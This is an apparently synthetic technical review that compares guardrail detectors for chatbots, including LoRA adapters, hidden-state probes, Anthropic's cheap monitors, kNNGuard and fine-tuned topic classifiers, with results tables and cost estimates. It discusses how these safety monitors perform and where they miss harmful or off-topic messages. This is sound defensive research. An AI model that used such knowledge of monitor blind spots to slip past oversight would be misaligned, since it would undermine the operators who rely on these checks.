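LoRA-Guard, from 2024, uses LoRA without changing how the chat model writes. Elesedy and colleagues gave the model two paths that share nearly all its weights. To check a text and then write a reply, the system works as follows:

1. It converts the text into tokens and then into lists of numbers, as the chat model normally does.
2. It switches the LoRA addition on and runs the text through the model's layers.
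3. A small classification head, called the guard head, converts the resulting hidden state into a probability that the text is harmful.
4. If the text passes, the system switches the addition off and runs the original layers.
5. The ordinary language-model head predicts the next token of the reply.

In symbols, the two paths for a text x are

harm score = h_guard(f′(φ(x))) and next-token scores = h_chat(f(φ(x))).

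Here φ converts tokens into numbers, f is the original layers, and f′ is the same layers with the adapter on. Training changes only f′ and h_guard, and neither appears in the second formula, so training doesn't change the chat model's predictions.

Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard adapters for three chat models on ToxicChat. This dataset has 10,165 messages from users of an online chatbot, with the chatbot's replies and labels that mark harm. The table compares LoRA-Guard's median result over three training runs with the results of other detectors. The last two rows show Llama 3 8B with only a new head, and the same model with no training, asked whether a text is harmful.

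| Detector | Area under precision-recall curve | Precision | Recall | F1 | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 3.4 million |
| LoRA-Guard on Llama 2 7B | 0.91 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 4.2 million |
| LoRA-Guard on TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 4.5 million |
| T5, fine-tuned on ToxicChat | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 738 million |
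| Llama Guard, not trained on ToxicChat | 0.63 | – | – | – | 6.7 billion |
| Llama 3 8B with only a new head | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.70 | about 4,000 |
| Llama 3 8B, asked directly | – | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.44 | None |

Training made the chat model much better at detecting harm, and a good part of the gain came from the LoRA adapter. A more complex head, with two hidden layers and about five million parameters, reached only 0.80 on Llama 3 8B. The LoRA adapter did better with fewer parameters, apparently because it changes how the model processes the text.

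However, the adapter was no more accurate than an ordinary separate classifier. A 738-million-parameter version of Google's T5 language model, fine-tuned on the same dataset, scored 0.89, which is within the variation between LoRA-Guard's training runs. The adapter looks better when compared only with Llama Guard, because Llama Guard had not learned ToxicChat's definition of harm. Llama Guard also judged only the users' messages, while LoRA-Guard saw the replies too.

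The adapter for Llama 3 8B needs less extra memory than T5, because it adds less than 1% as many parameters as T5 has. But each check takes more computation, because it runs all eight billion parameters of the chat model, about ten times as many as T5 has. An insurer with a server and plenty of memory would probably find T5 faster.

### Weak results on a second dataset

LoRA-Guard did less well on a set of 1,680 messages that OpenAI had labeled with eight categories of harm. After training on part of this set, the adapters caught only 34% to 44% of the harmful messages in the rest. Elesedy and colleagues attribute much of this low recall to missing labels. OpenAI left a label blank when it was unsure about a category, and the researchers counted any message with a blank as harmful, so an adapter that correctly passed a harmless message could be marked as missing a harmful one. They also left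 the threshold at 0.5, and a lower one would have caught more harmful messages.

The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.82 to 0.83, which is probably only a little better than chance. One version of the adapter caught every "harmful" message with a precision of 0.76. It seems to have flagged almost everything. If it did, about three quarters of the test messages counted as harmful, and random scores would give an area of about 0.76.

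Elesedy and colleagues also tested each adapter on the dataset it hadn't been trained on. The Llama 3 adapter trained on OpenAI's set scored 0.39 on ToxicChat, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on ToxicChat. The lower score varied by 0.30 across three training runs. Choosing a new threshold wouldn't raise it. They suggest that ToxicChat contains kinds of harm missing from OpenAI's set, and it also includes jailbreak attempts. The adapter trained on OpenAI's set also had only about 1,000 training examples, a quarter as many as the other.

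The adapters trained on ToxicChat scored 0.79 to 0.81 on OpenAI's set, close to the adapters trained on that set. Elesedy and colleagues see this as good generalisation, but the evidence is weak because so many of the messages in OpenAI's set counted as harmful.

A December 2024 revision of the study used newer Llama models and trained the adapters on BeaverTails, a dataset of about 30,000 messages and replies with 14 categories of harm. The adapter for Llama 3.1 8B had an F1 of 0.88 on BeaverTails, compared with 0.68 for Llama Guard 3 8B, but its false-positive rate was also higher, at 15% compared with 3%. On OpenAI's set, this time without the ambiguous messages, the adapter wrongly flagged 51% of the harmless ones. Elesedy and colleagues think this is because BeaverTails has a low threshold for labelling something unsafe. Changing the training data did not make the adapter work well on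 ToxicChat, where its area under the curve was 0.36, though Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 0.32.

### LR-Guard

*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LR-Guard, a more recent approach that adds a form of reasoning that doesn't require the model to write anything. It attaches two LoRA adapters to Llama 3.1 8B and leaves the original weights frozen.

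LR-Guard appends 32 special tokens to the user's message. Eight are for the most plausible harmless reading, eight for the most plausible harmful reading, and 16 for comparing them. The model processes all 32 in one pass with the guard adapter on, then writes a verdict and lists any unsafe phrases. If the operator wants an explanation, the other adapter turns the hidden states and the preceding context into ordinary text. LR-Guard learned to match the hidden states and verdicts of ARBITER, an earlier model that writes out both readings in full.

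Islam and colleagues trained three versions, each on a different dataset of harmful and harmless messages, and tested each version on all three datasets. The table shows F1 scores for harmful messages, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Tested on AEGIS 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
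| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

LR-Guard was about as accurate as the best separate classifiers on their own training domains. The T5 classifier scored 82.2 on ToxicChat, 1.5 points below LR-Guard, but the test contains only about 360 harmful messages, so the difference could be due to chance. On WildGuardMix, LR-Guard tied with WildGuard, a guard model trained on the same data, and scored slightly below CoLaGuard 8B's 89.4. Its clearest advantage was over ARBITER, which was similarly accurate but took 9.8 seconds per message on an Nvidia H100 processor, compared with 0.5 seconds for LR-Guard. Leaving out the list of unsafe phrases cut LR-Guard's time to 0.07 seconds.

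All three versions lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but less than LoRA-Guard did. On ToxicChat, the loss came from false positives. The versions trained on other datasets caught at least as many harmful messages as the version trained on ToxicChat, but their false-positive rates were 4.4% and 5.3%, compared with its 1.4%. A stricter threshold might recover some of the lost accuracy. On WildGuardMix, the version trained on ToxicChat had the opposite problem and caught only 63% of harmful messages. The version trained on WildGuardMix had the highest false-positive rate, flagging 40% of the harmless messages in AEGIS 2.0.

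### Can a guardrail adapter learn topics?

LoRA-Guard and LR-Guard learned only from harm labels, so their scores don't show how well they would detect soup recipes or harmless medical questions. The closest result to a topic score is for the BeaverTails category that covers controversial topics and politics. Elesedy and colleagues gave each BeaverTails category its own output in the guard head. The area under the precision-recall curve was 0.47 to 0.54 for the politics category, compared with 0.87 for privacy violations. Politics was one of the harder categories to detect. It is also a category of harm, so it wouldn't necessarily include an ordinary question about an election.

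The topic-following version of Llama 3 8B is better evidence. Sreedhar and colleagues used LoRA to train a model the same size as LoRA-Guard's largest, and it learned to refuse 81% of human-written off-topic messages while wrongly refusing only 0.5% of on-topic ones. A similar LoRA adapter with a guard head could probably learn the same distinction and return a score without affecting the chat model's replies. This adapter would need a separate test, because recognising an off-topic message and writing a refusal are different training tasks.

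The operator would also have to decide whether the adapter should read the system prompt. LoRA-Guard has fixed categories, and Elesedy and colleagues note that changing them requires retraining. An adapter trained on many different system prompts, as the topic-following model was, could probably avoid the retraining.

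## Can a detector that reads hidden states match a separate guard model?

A hidden-state detector avoids the second run of the chat model that LoRA-Guard needs for each check. But it can't change how the chat model processes the text, so it has to use the hidden states as they are.

### Why the detector needs no second run

Each layer of a chat model turns the hidden states from the previous layer into new ones:

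h_ℓ = F_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁).

A LoRA adapter in the first layer changes F₁ and therefore h₁. Every later layer then receives a different input, even layers the adapter doesn't modify, so the system can't reuse the results it computed for the reply. A hidden-state detector doesn't change any F_ℓ. It copies the hidden states it needs and does a small calculation on them.

Krishna and colleagues at Apple counted about 7.2 trillion arithmetic operations for Qwen2.5 7B to read 500 tokens, and 7,168 more for a linear probe. The probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each of the 3,584 numbers in a single hidden state.

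These savings assume that the chat model will read the message anyway. A small classifier in front of it could stop off-topic messages before the chat model reads them, but this would save the insurer little if only 2% of its messages are off-topic.

### Apple's comparison with separate guards

Krishna and colleagues call their detectors Disentangled Safety Adapters. One equation covers all of them:

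S(h(x, y | θ) | φ) = s.

Here x is the user's message, y is the chat model's reply, and θ is the chat model's weights. The hidden states h are the detector's input, and s is its verdict. Training changes only φ, the detector's own weights. The researchers tried three designs:

- A linear probe reads the hidden states of one layer, which the researchers chose by testing several.
- A stack of small bottleneck layers runs beside the chat model and takes in hidden states from every layer. Each bottleneck squeezes its input down to 32 numbers and expands it again. This design adds 0.18% to the chat model's computation.
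- A side network is a miniature copy of the chat model, with hidden states one sixteenth as long and half as many attention heads. It also takes in hidden states from every layer. Before training it as a detector, the researchers taught it to imitate the full model's predictions. It adds 0.77% to the computation, and in their unoptimised code it made each run about 5% slower.

For comparison, they used LoRA to turn a second copy of each chat model into a separate guard, which adds 100%. They trained the detectors and guards on the same four tasks: recognising hate speech (ToxiGen), unsafe user messages (AEGIS 2.0), unsafe replies (BeaverTails) and factual errors in summaries (Summedits). The table shows the AUC on each task.

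| Chat model | Detector | ToxiGen | AEGIS 2.0 | BeaverTails | Summedits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| | Separate 7B guard | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Linear probe | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| | Side network | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| | Separate 14B guard | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
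| Mistral 7B | Linear probe | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| | Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| | Separate 7B guard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Linear probe | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| | Side network | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| | Separate 9B guard | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

On both Qwen models, the side network equalled or beat the separate guard on all four tasks. On Mistral and Gemma, the separate guard was slightly ahead each time. The side network's scores hardly changed from one chat model to another, but the separate guard's score on AEGIS 2.0 was 0.90 with Qwen and 0.94 with Mistral and Gemma.

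The Qwen result may be due more to weak guards than to a strong side network. The Qwen guards did worse than a linear probe on ToxiGen, even though LoRA can adjust the whole model. Krishna and colleagues found training unstable on Mistral and Gemma, so for those models they trained every detector three times and kept the one that did best on validation data. They don't report doing this for Qwen. The Mistral and Gemma comparisons are therefore probably fairer. In those, the side network's AUC was 0.01 to 0.04 lower than the guards', and it avoided over 99% of the extra computation.

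The linear probe was nearly as good as the side network at spotting hate speech but much worse at finding factual errors. To find an error, a detector has to compare a summary with its source, and the result may not be available in a simple form in any one layer. The bottleneck layers usually performed better than the probe but worse than the side network, with scores of 0.72 to 0.83 on Summedits.

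Small separate guards, with 25 to 51 million parameters, scored 0.89 to 0.92 on the first three tasks. The linear probe was no better on some of these tasks, so an operator can't assume that a probe will be more accurate than a small classifier. On Summedits, however, the small guards scored only 0.59 to 0.62.

### What Apple's test can show about topics

The guards and side networks started from the same chat models and were trained on the same labels, so this comparison isolates the effect of the detector's placement better than most comparisons do.

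But none of the four tasks has topic labels. Recognising a broad subject such as medicine may be easier than recognising subtle hate speech, since a chat model must identify a message's subject to answer it. Separating medical advice from medical cover may be more like Summedits, because the detector has to relate the message to a rule.

The separate guards received an instruction describing their task, such as deciding whether a message was harmful. Apple's built-in detectors received none, because it would have changed the chat model's computation. A built-in topic detector could benefit from the chat model's system prompt instead. An insurer's chat model, for example, has already read a description of its job, so its hidden states may reflect how a message relates to that job. Krishna and colleagues didn't test this.

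Like LoRA-Guard, these detectors would need retraining whenever the insurer's rules changed.

### Anthropic's cheap monitors

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compared how well built-in detectors and separate classifiers of several sizes recognised requests for help with biological weapons. Running a separate classifier on every message can be expensive. For example, screening messages with Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost of running the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

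The researchers trained three linear probes, which differ in how they combine the hidden states of a message's tokens. The simplest probe averages the hidden states, which works badly for long messages because 20 tokens of medical advice make up only 2% of the average in a 1,000-token message.

Another probe scores each token separately and keeps a running average:

average_t = 0.5 · score_t + 0.5 · average_t₋₁.

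The message's score is the highest value this average reaches. If the token scores jump from 0 to 1, the average rises to 0.5 after one token, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three. A short unwanted passage can therefore trigger the detector wherever it appears, while a single odd token has less effect.

The third probe adds a question to the end of the message, asking whether it contains harmful biological information, and reads the hidden state at the end of the question. The chat model has to process the extra text but can reuse its work on the message. The insurer could put its own bans in the question, which would let the probe take some account of a written policy, but the study didn't try this.

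Cunningham and colleagues also retrained a copy of the chat model's last layer. The copy uses the original model's computation from all earlier layers, so the check only has to run one extra layer and process the added question. This is a compromise between a probe, which leaves the model unchanged, and applying LoRA throughout the model.

Anthropic does not disclose the size of its models, so some of the costs below are illustrative. The last column lists the separate classifiers that were about as accurate, identified by their cost relative to the chat model.

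| Detector | Extra computation | Similar separate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | Worse than the smallest, at 0.6% |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between 2% and 9% |
| Retrained last layer | 4.25% | 25% |

The retrained layer slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used about six times as much compute. It performed nearly as well as a full-size classifier, and retraining more layers, up to 16, did not clearly improve the results. The researchers measured performance only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, the range in which an operator would set the threshold.

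All the detectors learned from about 70,000 synthetic prompts. The harmful test messages included 2,500 that human testers had written to attack other classifiers. Partly retrained models that performed as well as separate classifiers on the test messages did much worse than those classifiers on data like the training set. Cunningham and colleagues think that starting from a larger model helped the partly retrained models cope with unfamiliar messages. If this also holds for topics, testing a built-in detector on data like its training set could make it look worse than it would be on customers' messages.

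The small separate classifiers might have done better with more training data or with training to imitate a larger model. The researchers also didn't test attacks aimed directly at the new detectors. This omission matters more for a company trying to block weapons research than for an insurer whose customers occasionally ask its chatbot for recipes.

### Using a probe to decide when to run a guard

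An operator can use both kinds of detector. The probe checks every message and passes only suspicious ones to a slower guard. If the probe passes on a share f of acceptable messages, the average cost is

cost = cost of probe + f · cost of guard.

Suppose the insurer's probe adds 0.1% to the chat model's compute and passes on 5% of acceptable messages to a guard as large as the chat model. The total added compute is 0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%, compared with 100% for running the guard on every message. Off-topic messages add only a little more because they are rare.

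Cunningham and colleagues found that such combinations could use less than a tenth of the compute of a full-size classifier without a significant loss of accuracy. Some were even slightly more accurate than the large classifier alone, because the probe cleared harmless messages that the large classifier would have flagged. However, an unwanted message that the probe clears never reaches the large classifier, so the probe's threshold for flagging messages has to be low.

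*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a variation for detecting misuse of Google's chat model. The system uses the probe's result when the score is very high or very low, and sends uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of cases gave a lower error rate than using either detector alone, though the error bars were wide. For the insurer, the probe could handle clear cases such as requests for soup recipes, and a guard model that reads the written policy could settle borderline questions about physiotherapy.

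### Comparing messages with prototypes

A probe needs labeled examples, and a new operator may have few. *Efficient LLM Moderation with Multi-Layer Latent Prototypes* (Chrabąszcz, Szatkowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that learns from about a thousand examples. At each layer, it averages the hidden states of the safe and harmful training messages separately. The detector then checks which of these two averages, called prototypes, a new message is closer to.

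It uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how hidden states normally vary:

d(h, μ) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where h is the message's hidden state, μ is the prototype and Σ is the covariance matrix. The matrix records how much each number in the hidden state varies and which numbers vary together. A difference in a direction where messages always vary a lot, perhaps because some are longer than others, therefore counts for less than the same difference in a direction where they are usually alike.

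The detector converts the distances in each layer into a probability of harm, Pₗ, and combines the layers:

score = σ(Σ wₗ · Pₗ).

The function σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. Training sets the weights wₗ and pushes many of them to zero, so the detector uses only the most informative layers. The whole calculation adds less than 0.001% to the compute needed to process the message.

Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained the detector on WildGuardMix, WildGuard's own training data, and tested it on eight collections of harmful and harmless messages.

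| Detector | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Prototypes on OLMo 2 7B | 90.2 |
| WildGuard | 88.9 |
| Prototypes on Llama 8B | 88.3 |
| Prototypes on Mistral 7B | 87.6 |
| Prototypes on Qwen3 8B | 86.0 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 85.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.6 |

The prototype detector beat WildGuard on only one of the four chat models, and almost two thirds of that lead came from one test set, ToxicChat. Still, all four versions came within three points of WildGuard, which requires running a separate large model. The choice of distance made a big difference. The Llama version scored 77.2 with straight-line distance and only the last layer. Switching to the Mahalanobis distance raised this to 86.3, and adding more layers raised it to 88.3.

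The method would suit a list of banned topics, because an operator could add a prototype for each one. But Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested it only on detecting harm, and a single average may describe "everything outside insurance" poorly, since off-topic requests such as soup recipes and Python scripts have little in common.

### kNNGuard

*kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) requires no training. It stores the last-token hidden state at nine layers for each of 50 allowed and 50 unwanted examples. Because it stores individual examples instead of averages, the examples in a class needn't resemble one another.

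To check a new message, the system finds the 13 stored examples closest to it in each layer. As *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* sets out, it first rescales the hidden states using the average and spread of the stored examples. The distance dᵢ to an example is one minus the cosine similarity, and the layer's score is a weighted vote:

sₗ = Σ (yᵢ / dᵢ) / Σ (1 / dᵢ),

where yᵢ is 1 for an unwanted example and 0 for an allowed one. For simplicity, suppose there are only three neighbours: two unwanted examples at distances of 0.2 and 0.25 and an allowed one at 0.5. Their votes have weights of 5, 4 and 2, so the score is 9/11, or 0.82.

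The system then averages the nine scores, giving more weight to layers that separate the stored classes well:

score = Σ αₗ · sₗ, where αₗ = exp(Jₗ) / Σ exp(Jₘ).

Jₗ is the squared distance between the two class averages divided by the spread within the classes.

A small embedding model produces a second score by the same kind of vote. If one score is further from 0.5 than the other by more than 0.1, the system uses that score alone. Otherwise, it blends the two. For example, a hidden-state score of 0.82 is 0.32 from 0.5 and an embedding score of 0.40 is 0.10 from it, so the result is 0.82.

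Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026) reports F1 scores for three topical domains: 99.1% for coding instructions, 99.3% for code outputs and 95.3% for medical prompts. The false-positive rate was at most 0.9% in each. The mean F1 for its three security domains (general safety, jailbreaks and prompt injection) was about 76.9%, as implied by the six-domain average of 87.4%, because the page doesn't list those scores separately.

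| Detector | Average F1 | Time per message |
|---|---|---|
| kNNGuard, topical domains | 97.9% | About 47 ms |
| kNNGuard, security domains | About 76.9% | About 47 ms |
| NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Topic Guard V1 | 82.7% | 126 ms |
| NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 | 79.2% | 455 ms |

Mindgard tested the NVIDIA guards only on relevant domains and warns that the results are not fully comparable. If the topic guard's score covers the same three topical domains, kNNGuard beat it by about 15 points. kNNGuard may have scored slightly below the safety guard on security, so its advantage seems to be in detecting topics.

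The impressive topical result doesn't show that kNNGuard's advantage came from using hidden states. It had 100 labeled examples from each domain, while the topic guard is a general model that takes its rules as text. A fairer comparison would be with the topic guard, or a small classifier, fine-tuned on the same examples. Coding and medicine are also broad subjects, so the result may not carry over to finer distinctions.

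Mindgard, which carried out the research with Lancaster University, is an AI security company, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The later audit covered harmful content and factual errors, not topics. On short messages from AEGIS 2.0, the AUC was 0.81 with one chat model and 0.75 with another. Apple's linear probes scored 0.88 to 0.92 on the same dataset after training on about 30,000 examples. The chat models and test samples differed, but the gap suggests that 100 examples are too few to train a detector for something as complicated as harm.

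kNNGuard may also save less computation than a simple probe. In the setup that the audit describes, the system puts special instructions in front of each message, telling the model to classify it as on-topic or off-topic. The chat model doesn't normally read those instructions, so the system needs a separate run to get the hidden states. Mindgard describes the instructions as optional, and an operator could leave them out to reuse the chat model's normal run, perhaps with some loss of accuracy.

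The method's clearest practical advantage is that the insurer can change its rules by replacing examples. Mindgard reports that storing 100 examples took 8 seconds, compared with nearly seven hours for LoRA fine-tuning on 13,854 prompts. Storing all 13,854 took about 7 minutes, and LoRA fine-tuning on 100 would take about three minutes at the same rate per prompt.

### Tests with topic or task labels

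No published study appears to have trained a guardrail adapter and a separate classifier on the same banned topics and compared them. Mindgard's comparison with NVIDIA's topic guard is the closest. Other studies test whether hidden-state detectors can identify requests outside a chatbot's scope, but they compare the detectors with each other or with chat models trained to refuse.

In *SCOPE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Llama 2 7B to reject requests outside a service's scope, using the layer that worked best on development data. The AUC was almost exactly 1 when the service allowed travel requests but not banking requests.

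A harder test used only banking requests, with 38 kinds allowed and 39 unwanted. The AUC was 0.958, and the detector wrongly flagged 18% of allowed requests when set to catch 95% of unwanted ones. At those rates, the insurer's detector would flag 190 off-topic messages a week and about 1,780 acceptable ones, so fewer than one in ten flags would be correct.

The other methods did much worse on this test, with AUCs of at most 0.70. But most of them measured how unusual a request was, while the probe was trained on labeled unwanted requests. An operator without such examples could use the method in *Conversational Context Classification* (2026), which draws a boundary around the hidden states of acceptable conversation turns and flags anything outside it.

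*Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared a probe with several ways of training the chat model itself using LoRA. The probe was a small network that read the average hidden state from every layer of Mistral 7B. One training method taught the model to write a refusal, another taught it to prefer refusals in pairs of possible replies, and a third, called circuit breakers, disrupted its hidden states when it received an unwanted request.

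One chatbot had to accept language tasks, such as summarising and judging the sentiment of reviews, and the other mathematics and programming. All the trained detectors and models rejected at least 95% of the kinds of task they had learned to reject. The table shows how they handled allowed tasks and unwanted tasks that were missing from their training.

| Method | Language: allowed tasks refused | Language: new unwanted tasks refused | Maths and code: allowed tasks refused | Maths and code: new unwanted tasks refused |
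|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 10% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| LoRA, written refusals | 1% | 28% | 0% | 52% |
| LoRA, preferences | 1% | 54% | 1% | 78% |
| LoRA, circuit breakers | 10% | 79% | 16% | 96% |
| Probe | 19% | 91% | 4% | 93% |

The probe was much better at rejecting unfamiliar tasks than a model trained with LoRA on written refusals, but it also refused more allowed tasks. The study gives only one operating point for each method, so part of the difference may come from how readily each one refuses rather than how well it tells allowed and unwanted tasks apart. The LoRA-trained model also improved greatly when its training data contained more kinds of unwanted task.

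The labels in this study mostly distinguish tasks rather than subjects. A request to summarise a news article differs from a request to judge a film review partly in the wording of the instruction, which a detector could learn to recognise. But the insurer's allowed and unwanted questions can have the same form. Yunis and colleagues found, however, that several methods could restrict a chatbot to summarising news and no other texts, which is closer to a topic rule.

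In *Scoping LLMs*, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues used linear probes to restrict two small Llama models to science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The table shows the share of exam questions each system answered correctly, counting every rejected question as wrong. A perfect detector would leave the STEM score unchanged and reduce the scores for other subjects to zero.

| System | STEM | Humanities | Social sciences | Other |
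|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, unrestricted | 50.7% | 67.0% | 59.4% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with a probe | 43.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B as its own classifier | 48.6% | 54.5% | 65.3% | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, unrestricted | 38.2% | 51.0% | 44.1% | 52.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B with a probe | 20.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

When the researchers used the larger model as its own classifier, it let most of the unwanted questions through, while a probe on the same model stopped nearly all of them. The hidden states contained the information needed to detect these questions, even though the model used it poorly when classifying them.

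The probe seems to have affected allowed questions more than Delcourt and colleagues acknowledge. They call the effect minimal, but if the questions that passed were as difficult as the rest, their figures imply that the probe wrongly rejected about 14% of STEM questions on the larger model and 47% on the smaller one. A higher threshold might have given a better balance. The allowed and unwanted questions came from the same exam collection, so the test was in-domain.

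**Topics within a reply.** Mallagundla and Patel's token-by-token detectors scored 95% to 98% macro F1 on synthetic text about seven business topics when they read the hidden states directly. The detectors were trained on replies written by another model, but they also worked on the chat model's own replies, where most versions assigned at least 90% of the tokens to a topic the user had asked about.

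These detectors had no label for text outside the seven topics. When the researchers inserted jokes and small talk, the detectors usually labeled them as general news. An operator could try to identify such text by the detector's low confidence, but the AUC ranged from 0.51 (close to chance) to 0.92, depending on the design. Mallagundla and Patel suggest adding an off-topic label, which the insurer would need to catch soup recipes as well as medical advice.

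## Can a classifier fine-tuned for one application do as well or better?

The insurer could train a classifier on its own rules and its own customers' messages. A bank couldn't use it, but the classifier would have only one boundary to learn and wouldn't need a policy included with every message. A small model trained this way often performs as well as a much larger one that has only a prompt. But in the test most like the insurer's situation, the trained classifier still missed about half of the off-topic messages.

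### From a definition to a threshold

The procedure is much the same whichever model the operator trains:

1. Write a definition of the unwanted topic that settles the difficult cases.
2. Collect acceptable messages, and collect or generate unwanted ones.
3. Add near misses, which are messages just on either side of the boundary.
4. Fine-tune a small model on most of the examples.
5. Set the threshold on messages held out from training.
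6. Label a sample of real messages once the chatbot is running, add them to the training data and train again.

Microsoft's *Custom categories (preview)* describes a commercial version of the first steps. The customer gives the category a name and a detailed definition, then supplies examples that belong to it and, optionally, examples that don't. The insurer would be unwise to leave out the examples that don't belong, because they include half of its near misses.

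If all the unwanted training examples were soup recipes and Python scripts, the classifier could classify them all correctly by treating medical vocabulary as a sign of an acceptable message. It would then accept "Do I need a dermatologist?" as readily as "Will you pay for a dermatologist?" *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* found that near misses like the first question are also the hardest messages to detect, so a classifier needs the most training on them. Examples from unrelated topics are still useful and are easy to collect. In *DROID*, Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025) trained a detector of unsupported requests with both synthetic examples and text from unrelated sources.

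The insurer would need to set the threshold on messages held out of training, because a model usually separates its training examples better than new ones. To aim for a false-positive rate of 1%, it would want about 1,000 held-out acceptable messages, because with only 100 the threshold would depend on a single message. The default threshold of 0.5 is often too low for a classifier trained on equal numbers of acceptable and off-topic messages, since off-topic messages are much rarer in live traffic.

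For the last step, the insurer can't rely on flagged messages alone, since they exclude the off-topic messages the classifier missed. A random sample includes them, but only about ten of every 500 messages would be off-topic.

### Generating realistic off-topic messages

A new chatbot has few or no real off-topic messages to train a classifier on. Lakara and colleagues at the bank JPMorgan Chase faced this problem with a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product. They took 250 acceptable queries from its users and had a language model write 250 off-topic ones.

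Since only the off-topic queries are synthetic, a classifier could learn to recognise machine writing instead of the subject. Fence, their method, tries to prevent this with three language models:

- The **generator** reads some real queries and a definition of the chatbot's scope. It writes off-topic queries from scratch or by altering real ones.
- The **discriminator** receives one real and one synthetic query, guesses which is which from the language alone, and explains its guess.
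- The **optimizer** rewrites the generator's prompt, keeping the features that fooled the discriminator and removing those that gave the synthetic query away.

The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or the optimizer finds nothing worth changing. Lakara and colleagues kept the discriminator's prompt fixed. When they let that prompt change too, the discriminator gradually started picking out the harmful query in each pair, which was an easy way to succeed because all the synthetic queries broke the rules.

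Repeatedly rewriting the training queries greatly improved the classifier's performance on real messages. A classifier trained on queries from a single pass of the generator had a macro F1 of 0.45, compared with 0.66 for one trained on the final queries. The lower score is consistent with a classifier that had learned to spot machine writing, since the test contained none.

Synthetic examples can also have the wrong labels. *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) addresses this by having language models debate each example. The method needs a written policy and 10 to 30 unlabeled sample texts. A model first lists the ways cases can vary, such as whether an answer mentions symptoms or doses. It then picks one variation and a label at random, and writes a borderline case that should have that label.

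Next, an advocate model always argues that the label is right. Two judges, one strict and one lenient, give their own verdicts and can change them after reading the arguments. If both agree with the label within two rounds, the system adds the example to the training set. Otherwise, the generator rewrites the example using the judges' objections, and the system discards it if repeated attempts fail.

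In one case, the generator had to write an answer about eye infections that was not health advice. Its first attempt explained how the symptoms of bacterial and viral conjunctivitis differ. One judge flagged this as information a reader could use to make a health decision, so the generator wrote a new version that only named the types. The insurer would likewise have to decide what its own ban covers.

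The debate seems essential. In one comparison, a classifier trained on debated examples correctly classified about 85% of human-labeled test cases. Accuracy fell to 58% when the examples weren't checked, and to 53% when a single model criticised and revised its own examples, perhaps because its critiques tended to support its first judgment.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to detect off-topic messages without using any in training. The model receives a message and three possible purposes, and has to choose one or answer "out of scope". Each acceptable message appears twice in training, once with its true purpose among the three and once with three wrong ones. For the insurer, "My kitchen ceiling came down last night" might appear with "renew a policy", "change an address" and "insure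 a pet", and the correct answer would be "out of scope". The model thus learns to recognise when none of the purposes fits.

### Against models with only a prompt

Lakara and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, on their 500 queries with LoRA. They also trained a classifier on an embedding model, Nomic Embed. The test set had 154 acceptable and 46 off-topic messages, all real and labeled by people. The last two columns below are calculated from the published accuracy and macro F1.

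| Detector | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Off-topic messages caught | Acceptable messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, trained with Fence | 76% | 0.66 | About 22 of 46 | About 24 of 154 |
| Nomic Embed, trained with Fence | 73% | 0.54 | About 9 | About 17 |
| GPT-5.2 with a prompt | 72% | 0.45 | About 2 | About 12 |
| Gemma 3 1B, untrained | 77% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
| A detector that never flags anything | 77% | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |

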